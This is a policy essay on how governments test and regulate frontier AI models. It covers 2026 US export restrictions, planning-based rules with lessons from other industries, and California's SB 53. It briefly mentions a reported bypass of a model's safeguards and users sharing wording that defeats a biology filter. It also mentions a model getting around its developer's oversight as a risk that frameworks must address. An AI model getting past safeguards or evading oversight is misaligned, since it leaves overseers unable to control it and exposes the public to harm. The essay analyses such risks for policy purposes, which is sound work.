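In June 2026, US officials restricted the release of several frontier models without publishing what result a model had to reach. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that an executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models for voluntary testing 30 days before general release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The order also told three federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. But Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

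On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this use of export law as unprecedented.

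Accounts of the danger differ. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a bypass that unlocked much more serious abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Without a published threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether either version would justify withdrawing a model.

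The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

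The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

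The June decisions looked much like approval regulation, despite the wording of the order. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result a disguised licensing system. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks this arrangement may be worse, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

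Officials have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed list of the cyber abilities that worry them could help attackers, and developers cannot easily train a model to pass a test they have not seen. But a regulator can keep the test questions secret and still publish which ability it measures and what level would stop a release. The companies taking part may know more about the criteria than the public. Mayer Brown points out that once the Commerce Department settles on technical parameters, it could publish them as an export control, which would tell all developers which thresholds concern the government.

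## Management-based rules that make the firm plan

If a regulator doesn't know the right test and can't defend a pass mark, it can instead require the developer to study how its model might cause harm, write down how it will test and control the model, and follow that plan. The regulator then checks the developer's work rather than the model itself.

### The planning cycle

Most management-based rules require some version of the cycle managers know as "plan-do-check-act". The firm looks for hazards, chooses controls, writes a plan and carries it out. It then checks whether the controls work and revises the plan if they don't. It keeps records throughout.

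In the biological-weapon example, the developer would start by asking how a novice might use the model, for instance to find materials or to learn why an experiment had failed. It would choose a control for each use, such as a filter on biology questions or identity checks for some users. Its plan would set out who runs each test and when, and which results lead to which controls.

Suppose the filter stops 99% of dangerous requests at launch. Six months later, the developer tests it again and finds that it stops only 80%, because users have shared a wording that gets past it. The developer then has to repair the filter and change the plan, perhaps to require monthly tests. Without the second test, the plan would still be based on the 99% figure.

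The records let an inspector compare the plan with what staff did. According to the National Academies, management-based rules may also require a firm to train its workers, make sure they understand the safety rules, and audit the whole programme periodically.

Firms sometimes run this cycle without a law requiring it. In the 1980s, more than a dozen accidents at US chemical facilities could have ended like the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Congress responded with the planning duty in section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash recount that the chemical industry's trade association wrote a similar programme for its members at around the same time.

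AI developers also began planning before most legislators acted. Several have published plans for managing severe risks since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A legal duty makes developers plan who would not have done so voluntarily, and makes it harder for the others to stop.

### Why a law would regulate planning

Coglianese and Lazer give two conditions for management-based rules: firms differ too much for one method to suit them all, and outcomes are too hard to measure for the regulator to set a target.

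Food and chemicals meet both conditions. The US workplace safety agency's planning rule for hazardous chemicals covered more than 25,000 facilities when Coglianese described it in the early 2000s, and the EPA's rule covered more than 70,000. No official could have written one set of instructions for all of them. In food safety, inspectors used to poke and smell meat, a crude way to measure contamination. Counting illnesses also worked poorly, because food can become contaminated in storage or in a kitchen, so investigators often struggled to trace a case to one factory.

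Coglianese adds that some disasters come from the way parts of a system interact, even when no single part is an obvious danger. A standard for each valve and tank will not prevent these disasters. Similarly, a model and a search tool might pass separate safety tests but together give a novice help that neither could give alone.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition on outcomes, but it is less clear whether it meets the condition on differences between firms. Some developers run their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse. Others publish their models for anyone to download, so a plan that relied on monitoring users would not work for them. A developer's newest model may also need different tests from its last one. But a handful of frontier developers differ far less than 70,000 chemical facilities do, so this condition supports planning rules less strongly for frontier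 AI than for the industries that first used them. An advantage of having so few developers is that a regulator could read every plan closely.

These conditions explain why a regulator might leave the details to firms. Coglianese argues that it should also require them to plan, because they have the knowledge but not enough reason to use it. A firm can almost always gather information about its own processes at the lowest cost, and its staff may be more willing to follow rules the firm wrote. But a disaster may harm society more than it costs the firm in losses and legal liability.

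### What a planning law can vary

Two laws can both require a plan and still have very different effects. The main choices are:

| Choice | Light version | Demanding version | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | The firm writes an "appropriate" plan | The law lists the hazards, tests and decisions that the plan must cover | How easily the firm can leave out an awkward subject |
| Duty to follow the plan | The firm may ignore it | Departing from it breaks the law | Whether the firm must act, and how much it is willing to promise |
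| Approval | The firm keeps or files the plan | The regulator must accept the plan before the firm proceeds | Who is responsible for a weak plan |
| Publication | Only the firm or the regulator sees it | Anyone can read it | Who can compare and criticise plans |
| Audit | The firm reviews itself | Outsiders review the firm | Whether anyone independent finds a problem |

Coglianese and Nash treat how much detail a rule should specify as an open question. A long list of what a plan must contain makes it harder for a firm to avoid a subject, but brings back some of the problems of prescriptive rules. A legislator writing such a list for frontier AI would have little to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems.

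Requiring firms to follow their plans can make the plans less ambitious. The Massachusetts toxics law does not require firms to carry out their plans, so a factory takes no legal risk by including an ambitious idea that it may later reject. If the plan were binding, the factory's lawyers would probably remove that idea. A legislator who makes plans binding therefore needs to be more specific about what they must contain, or firms will promise very little.

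Certification by a state-authorised planner, as in Massachusetts, is a weaker form of approval than a regulator's permission to operate. If the regulator itself must approve the plan, it can reject a weak one before anyone relies on it. But the regulator may find it awkward to punish the firm later for weaknesses in a plan it accepted.

Requiring developers to publish their plans adds a disclosure rule to the planning duty and lets researchers and competitors compare plans and point out what is missing. But a detailed plan for biological risks might show an attacker which routes the developer considers most dangerous. If the law lets the developer remove such passages, readers can't tell whether a gap is there because the developer removed something sensitive or because it never considered the problem.

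An audit can check whether a developer followed its own plan (compliance) or whether the plan is good enough (adequacy). A developer that follows a bad plan can still pass a compliance check.

### One clause and two plans

A management-based clause for the biological-weapon example might read:

> A developer shall write, publish and follow a plan for finding out whether each of its frontier models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The plan shall describe how a novice might use the model, the tests the developer will run, the results that would trigger further safeguards, and those safeguards. The developer shall name a person responsible for the plan, review the plan at least once a year, and keep records of all tests for five years.

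The clause fixes the subjects of the plan, makes the plan binding and public, and leaves out approval and outside audits. Two developers could comply with it as follows:

| Required content | Searching plan | Empty plan |
|---|---|---|
| How a novice might use the model | Outside biologists identify the stages of the work where novices usually fail, and the developer studies those first | "Novices may seek information relevant to biological threats" |
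| Tests | Laboratory troubleshooting tasks, given to a version of the model that has search tools and does not refuse; a trial with volunteers if it scores above 40% | "Appropriate evaluations before release" |
| Result that triggers safeguards | A score of 50% on the troubleshooting tasks | "A meaningful increase in risk" |
| Safeguards | A filter that outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat; no release if they succeed | "Leadership may consider further measures as appropriate" |
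| Person responsible | The head of safety, who can stop a release | The head of product |
| Review | After every new model, new tool or successful attack, and at least once a year | Every December |

The searching plan's 50% trigger includes a safety margin. Suppose the developer's biologists think a model becomes dangerous at 60%, and the developer's test scores have never risen by more than ten points between rounds. If that pattern holds, a model just below the trigger in one round should still be below 60% in the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety margins and testing frequency among the ways developers' real plans differ.

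The first developer, which took the clause seriously, might spend months and a good deal of money on its plan, while the second could finish in an afternoon. The first also carries most of the legal risk after release. Suppose both developers add a new search tool to their models and neither tests its model again. The first has broken the law, because its plan required a review after every new tool, and an inspector could prove the breach from its records. The second has complied, because its plan promised no such review.

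The regulator could tighten the clause by requiring a numerical trigger, but the second developer could then choose 99%. If the regulator also required a written justification, the developer could hire a consultant to write one. These additions would make an empty plan easier to recognise, but an expert in both biology and AI would still have to judge whether the number made sense. A management-based rule therefore shifts work for the regulator from writing the rule to reviewing the plans.

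Real plans have elements of both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published plans of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and many set thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.

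Parts of the same plans were thorough. xAI's set out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta's described scenarios that could lead to each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 plans would have scored 54%, three times the median.

These scores are limited evidence because Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written plans, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark also came from earlier work by SaferAI, the organisation where they did the study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

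### The case for planning rules in AI

Coglianese and Crum propose management-based regulation as the main form of AI regulation, largely because they think AI is too varied for fixed rules. A firm would document what its AI system is for, how it is used, and how it might fail or cause harm. It would then follow its own procedures for reducing those risks throughout training, testing and use.

Coverage would depend on the worst harm a system could cause. A film recommendation system might lose a streaming service some customers, which is too little harm to justify a law requiring a plan. Duties would become stricter as the potential harm grew, and general-purpose models would face broader duties than simple tools because people use these models for so many tasks. A system with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or a regulator's approval of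 the firm's plan.

The law could also require every plan to include certain practices, such as adversarial testing, or red teaming, and a review of the firm's plans and procedures by outside auditors with access to its documents, data and training records. Coglianese and Crum also suggest channels for reporting problems that appear after release, similar to the US aviation regulator's anonymous system for reports of dangerous behaviour by pilots.

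Coglianese and Crum illustrate what an outside reviewer might add with the case of a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or whether their paths would cross. The human driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum think a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, but the crash happened in the dark, which makes night-time testing easier to think of in hindsight.

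Requiring a practice by law does not ensure that a firm does it well. If the clause in the biological-weapon example required red teaming, the first developer could keep its 200 hours of attacks on the filter, while the second could hire two contractors for an afternoon and still have done some red teaming.

Coglianese and Crum's strongest reason for requiring planning is that some harms are hard to define in advance. A planning duty can make firms look for a wide range of harms and describe them more clearly, which a regulator could not do for them. The plans that companies published by 2025 were especially weak at looking for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies committed to a process for discovering them, and nine scored zero on that criterion. This could support a law that requires such a process, since companies did not commit to one voluntarily.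 It also suggests that a law requiring only "a plan" would not be enough.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main objection to management-based regulation is that it lets the developer, who has the most to gain from a release, decide how much risk is acceptable. Even an honest developer with good scientists could choose a level of risk that suits the company better than the public.

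Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost a developer $200 million in sales and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the testing is worth $1 billion to society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion, the testing is worth only $50 million to it. A developer that considered only its own finances would release the model without the extra tests.

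Published plans rarely show this choice. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied stated the probability at which they would consider a harm of a given size unacceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. Its plan left final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to the company's leadership. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described risk thresholds as often implicit in how developers choose to respond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

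Some companies also measured their risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that a rival's model already offered might not count. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, though it said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. There is some reason for this, since holding back may achieve little if a rival releases a model with the same ability. But if every company follows the least careful one, safeguards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its plan.

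Companies can also rewrite their plans. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may" and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether changes like these reflected learning or a weaker commitment, because the company did not explain them. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in a later version of its plan, but published its reasons at length.

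Coglianese and Crum accept that a planning duty needs continuing oversight. They compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which protects people only while somebody holds the other end. Without oversight, they warn, firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans they don't carry out. They therefore want regulators or other outsiders to audit firms, and the law to specify what information the auditors receive.

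This answers the objection only if the outsiders can judge the plan itself, not just whether the firm follows it. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would catch a skipped test but not a threshold set too high. Judging the threshold requires expertise that the National Academies warn regulators may lack, and a view of acceptable risk that does not come from the developer.

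A regulator could start by comparing plans. If one developer tests a version of its model that does not refuse and another developer skips that test, the regulator can ask the second why. This comparison doesn't require settled science, but it can only bring developers up to the best current practice. That practice was weakest in risk analysis, where even a combination of the best parts of all 12 plans scored 39%.

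Near misses, events that might have led to a disaster, could provide evidence from outside the plans. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that regulators work with industry to track them. Near misses may not predict disasters well enough to serve as a legal target, but they can help a regulator see whether its rules are working. For a frontier model, a near miss might be a user getting past the biology filter before the developer closes his account. If a developer's records showed 30 such cases and no change to its plan, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that the developer was managing the risk.

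## What management-based rules achieved in other industries

Researchers can best measure whether management-based rules reduce harm when the harm is common and recorded. Studies of toxic chemicals, contaminated juice and workplace injuries found improvements, though some were small. Coglianese and Crum cite the chemical and juice studies in support of management-based rules for AI, but caution that good results are "never guaranteed".

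### Toxic chemical releases

In the early 1990s, 14 US states introduced laws that, like the Massachusetts toxics law, required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through their reports to the Toxics Release Inventory to test whether releases fell further in those states than in the others. The comparison matters because reported releases fell nationwide by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, so a study of the 14 states alone might have credited the planning laws with a decline that was happening anyway.

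Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent waste at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies* that these plants cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants, a figure Bennear presented at a 2003 conference. They give no starting quantity, so the figure doesn't show whether the laws removed a large or small share of the pollution.

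Weight is also a rough measure of danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent poison. The plants reported their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention programmes, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Using the different dates on which states adopted their programmes, that study also found strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases.

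A duty to plan can reduce pollution even when the law, like the one in Massachusetts, doesn't require firms to carry out their plans. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the cost of looking for improvements, which leads firms to overlook some that would pay for themselves. Suppose a search costs a factory $20,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a change that saves $60,000. The expected saving is $15,000, so the factory won't search voluntarily. If the law requires the search and the factory finds the change, it has a financial reason to adopt it.

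Many participants at the conference thought that the largest environmental improvements need heavy investment or a different business strategy. They doubted that requiring firms to plan would be enough to persuade them to make such changes.

### Contaminated juice

FDA (1998) proposed a HACCP rule for juice after unpasteurised products caused outbreaks of illness and deaths. Minor and Parrett (2017) studied the rule's effect in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, using federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period. They found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year.

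The FDA expected the rule to cost $44 million to $58 million in its first year and $23 million a year after that, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of the rule. At $23 million a year, preventing each illness would cost about $45,000 to $50,000. Minor and Parrett nevertheless concluded that the benefits compared favourably with the costs. Official records miss many cases of food poisoning, so the rule may have prevented more illnesses than were counted.

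It is less clear how much of this improvement came from planning. The Mercatus Center argues that the solution for juice was pasteurisation, not HACCP. The rule also requires processors to reduce the most relevant germs in their juice at least 100,000-fold, which is a performance standard. Minor and Parrett's finding therefore applies to the combination of a duty to look for hazards, a required result, and a well-known way of achieving it.

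The US Department of Agriculture estimated that its HACCP rule for meat and poultry would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years. But in a passage that the Mercatus Center quotes, the department described itself as "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness" of the requirements against illness.

### Workplace safety plans in California

California's workplace safety rule shows what can happen when inspectors check only that a plan exists. Since 1991, employers have had to look for hazards, correct them, train workers, investigate injuries and keep a written programme. Inspectors have found more violations of this rule than of any other state workplace safety standard, citing it in about 25% of inspections (Insurance Journal, 2012). The most common violation was having no written programme.

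The research organisation RAND carried out the first evaluation of the rule, two decades after it took effect. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that injuries fell only at businesses that inspectors had cited under the rule's more specific provisions. John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the safety effects "real, but not very large". He thought they were small mainly because inspectors often looked no further than the employer's document.

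This suggests that making a firm write a programme achieves little if nobody checks whether the firm has trained its workers or corrected the hazards. It doesn't prove that a closer inspection would have had the same effect everywhere. Inspectors may have cited some businesses after an unusually bad year, and injuries there were likely to fall anyway.

Firms have reason to produce a plan without acting on it, because writing one is cheaper than changing how people work and an inspector can see the document more easily than the change. Coglianese and Nash add that a regulator can reward the wrong firms. One company may win approval for a management system that makes no difference, while another that has cut its pollution gets no credit because it lacks the paperwork.

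### Mixed results and a caution

Coglianese and Nash describe three more studies, all of private or voluntary programmes:

- Richard Andrews and his colleagues surveyed 3,200 factories in four industries. Some had adopted environmental management systems because their customers demanded it, and their managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than managers at factories without such systems. They reported no significant difference in air and water emissions or in compliance with the law.
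- Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme that the EPA and the metal finishing industry began in 1998. About 300 firms joined and showed improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme started. Johnston concluded that its own effect was limited at best.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied an EPA effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston. Water quality improved significantly, and they gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement actions that accompanied the plan.

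The American programmes also operated on top of extensive conventional regulation. Several people at the conference thought that planning works only, or works best, when firms face a credible threat of stricter rules. If they are right, the same planning duty might achieve less without that threat.

Coglianese and Nash concluded that the results of management-based strategies were "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. The summary of the version published as Coglianese and Nash (2006) still says that these strategies are unlikely to become the mainstay, but stresses that they deserve more consideration.

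Coglianese later argued, with Crum, that management-based rules should be the main form of AI regulation. That argument is compatible with this caution, because regulators can set and check limits on pollution but not yet on catastrophic risk from a model. The case for management-based rules in AI therefore depends more on the weakness of the alternatives than on the record of such rules in other industries.

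### Accidents too rare to count

Factories release toxic chemicals every year, but a drilling company may operate for decades without a disaster. According to the National Academies, management-based rules rest on the assumption that constant attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it from accident records.

Suppose an industry has one catastrophe every 20 years on average, and a new planning rule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises only from 61% to 78%, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the rule works. By the rule of three, the regulator would need 60 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even with the rate halved, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one.

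This problem affects every type of rule. Before 2010, the United States regulated offshore drilling mainly through detailed technical requirements, and many observers thought these worked well. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, President Obama said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer. The explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

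Six months later, US regulators completed a rule they had first proposed in 2006, requiring offshore operators to set up safety management programmes. The National Academies reported in 2018 that it was still difficult to determine whether this rule, or a similar one for pipelines, had reduced the risk of accidents. They also found that claims about the advantages of each type of regulation were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking.

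The National Academies also recorded a concern that pipeline operators might respond to flexible rules in "perfunctory or uneven ways", and advised regulators who could not audit and inspect firms to expect less from management-based rules. Where accidents are rare, an empty plan can also go unnoticed for years, because a firm with an empty plan will usually have no accidents, just like a firm with a thorough one.

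### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in the lower part of the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated how the aircraft could have exploded despite having a safety case.

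The ministry had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case, a team at the ministry did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

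#### What the safety case got wrong

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was a catastrophic fire started by the hot pipe. The ministry's team then had to assess the remaining hazards, and it rated this one "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the pipe's compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The safety case also didn't address the compartment's lack of a fire suppression system.

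Evidence of the danger was available before the safety case was finished. The pipe had been in the aircraft since about 1969, and Nimrods had leaked fuel repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

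#### Why nobody caught it

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and each organisation failed to check the work of the others:

- BAE Systems deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open when it handed over its work.
- The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.
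- QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed the problem, but they took no part in writing the safety case. Few even knew it existed, Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. He also recalled that officials signed off the completed document during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

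A compliance check would not have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with help from the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove the equipment safe. The review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within UK defence, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation.

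### What carries over to AI testing

It would be hard to repeat Bennear's study for frontier AI. She compared thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they usually offer the same model in every state, so a testing law in one state can change what users get in all of them. That leaves no clear comparison group. Comparing developers before and after a law would not help much either, because models and testing methods change too quickly to easily isolate the law's effect.

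Researchers also can't count the biological attacks that a developer's plan prevented, the way they can count pounds of chemicals or cases of food poisoning. They could instead study what developers do, as Bennear did with efforts to prevent waste at its source. For example, they could record how many dangerous abilities developers find before release rather than after, or how quickly developers repair a defeated safeguard. This would show whether planning had changed a developer's work, but not how much it had reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

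The juice study is particularly weak evidence that management-based rules would work for AI. A juice company that finds a risk of contamination can pasteurise its product, and scientists know how much heat kills the germs. A developer that finds its model can help a novice make a biological weapon has no equally reliable remedy. It can add filters and identity checks, but it may not know how much danger remains. Planning might still help the developer find the problem, but that is only part of what the juice rule achieved.

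When safety is expensive, planning duties may also produce less change in AI than in other industries. Some precautions pay for themselves, such as a test that finds a serious flaw before launch and saves the developer from withdrawing the model. Others, such as a long delay for more testing, may cost the developer more than it gains. A factory in the same position would often face a separate limit on its emissions, but a frontier developer may face no equivalent limit on its model.

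The lessons from California and the Nimrod apply more directly, because they concern how people write and check plans rather than the particular hazard. Neither case shows how common empty plans are. But a developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily assume the eleventh is "safe anyway". The Nimrod's engineers made that mistake with a danger much better understood than those of frontier AI.

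Frontier developers have some advantages over the firms in these studies. They have the money and staff to plan thoroughly, while Coglianese and Nash's participants doubted that many small and medium-sized firms could do so. There are also few enough frontier developers that a regulator could read the test reports behind each plan. A regulator who did this for the Nimrod would have found that 40% of the hazards were still open.

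## California's SB 53 clause by clause

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on testing are in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took "trust but verify" as its guiding principle. Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty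 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a frontier AI framework, the law's term for written protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk.

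This section discusses the wording that took effect in January 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026) still described the law's original design, in which companies choose their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

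### Sorting the clauses

The clauses of the section, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces in full, sort as follows:

| Clause | Type | Who wrote the standard | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Write and publish a framework that covers ten topics | Management-based, with disclosure | The legislature chose the topics and the developer writes the content | No framework on the website, or a framework that omits a topic |
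| (a) Implement the framework and comply with it | Management-based | The developer | The framework, compared with what staff did |
| (b)(1) Review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" | Management-based | The legislature set the interval and the developer decides what to update | A year without a review |
| (b)(2) Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Disclosure | The legislature | A changed framework with no notice or no justification |
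| (c)(1) Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new or substantially modified model by the time of release | Disclosure | The legislature | A release with no report, or a report that omits a required fact |
| (c)(2) Include summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Disclosure | The legislature decided what to publish and the developer decides what to assess | A report without the summaries |
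| (d) Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Disclosure to a regulator | The legislature set a three-month interval, but the developer may choose another reasonable one | An assessment that the developer did not summarise on schedule |
| (e) Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Disclosure | The legislature | The statement, with evidence that it was misleading |

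Clause (c)(1) and part of clause (e) apply to all frontier developers, and the rest apply only to large ones. The basic facts in (c)(1) include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, none of which requires a test. A developer can publish the whole report as part of its system card, the document that many developers already release with a new model.

Internal use in clause (d) means use by the developer, for example to write code or carry out research. Developers send summaries of the risks from this use to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. Clause (e) does not apply to a false statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

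### The ten topics

The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, which New York's amended law shares:

1. Using national standards, international standards and industry best practices.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments.
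4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering.
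8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The list sets the topics but not what the developer must write about them. For example, a framework can cover the first topic without adopting any particular standard. Under the sixth, the developer explains how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, so it helps define one of its own disclosure duties.

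### Whether the law requires any test

No clause in section 22757.12 directly requires a developer to evaluate a model. The second topic comes closest, but the developer only has to describe how it approaches thresholds. The reporting clauses don't require evaluation either. The transparency report summarises assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework, and the summaries for the state cover "any assessment" of internal use, so a developer that had assessed nothing would have no results to summarise.

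The law arguably requires more than this. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document in which the developer declined to assess anything might not count as a framework. The third and fourth topics also assume that assessments exist. But even if a court agreed, a developer could make an assessment without testing the model, for example by asking two biologists to write a memo about what a model of that size could probably do.

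The law's history supports the narrower reading. SB 1047 explicitly required developers to assess models before release, and legislators did not carry that duty over to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosure among the requirements they removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill set no particular standards and that developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer may answer no. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that a company could comply while admitting in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks.

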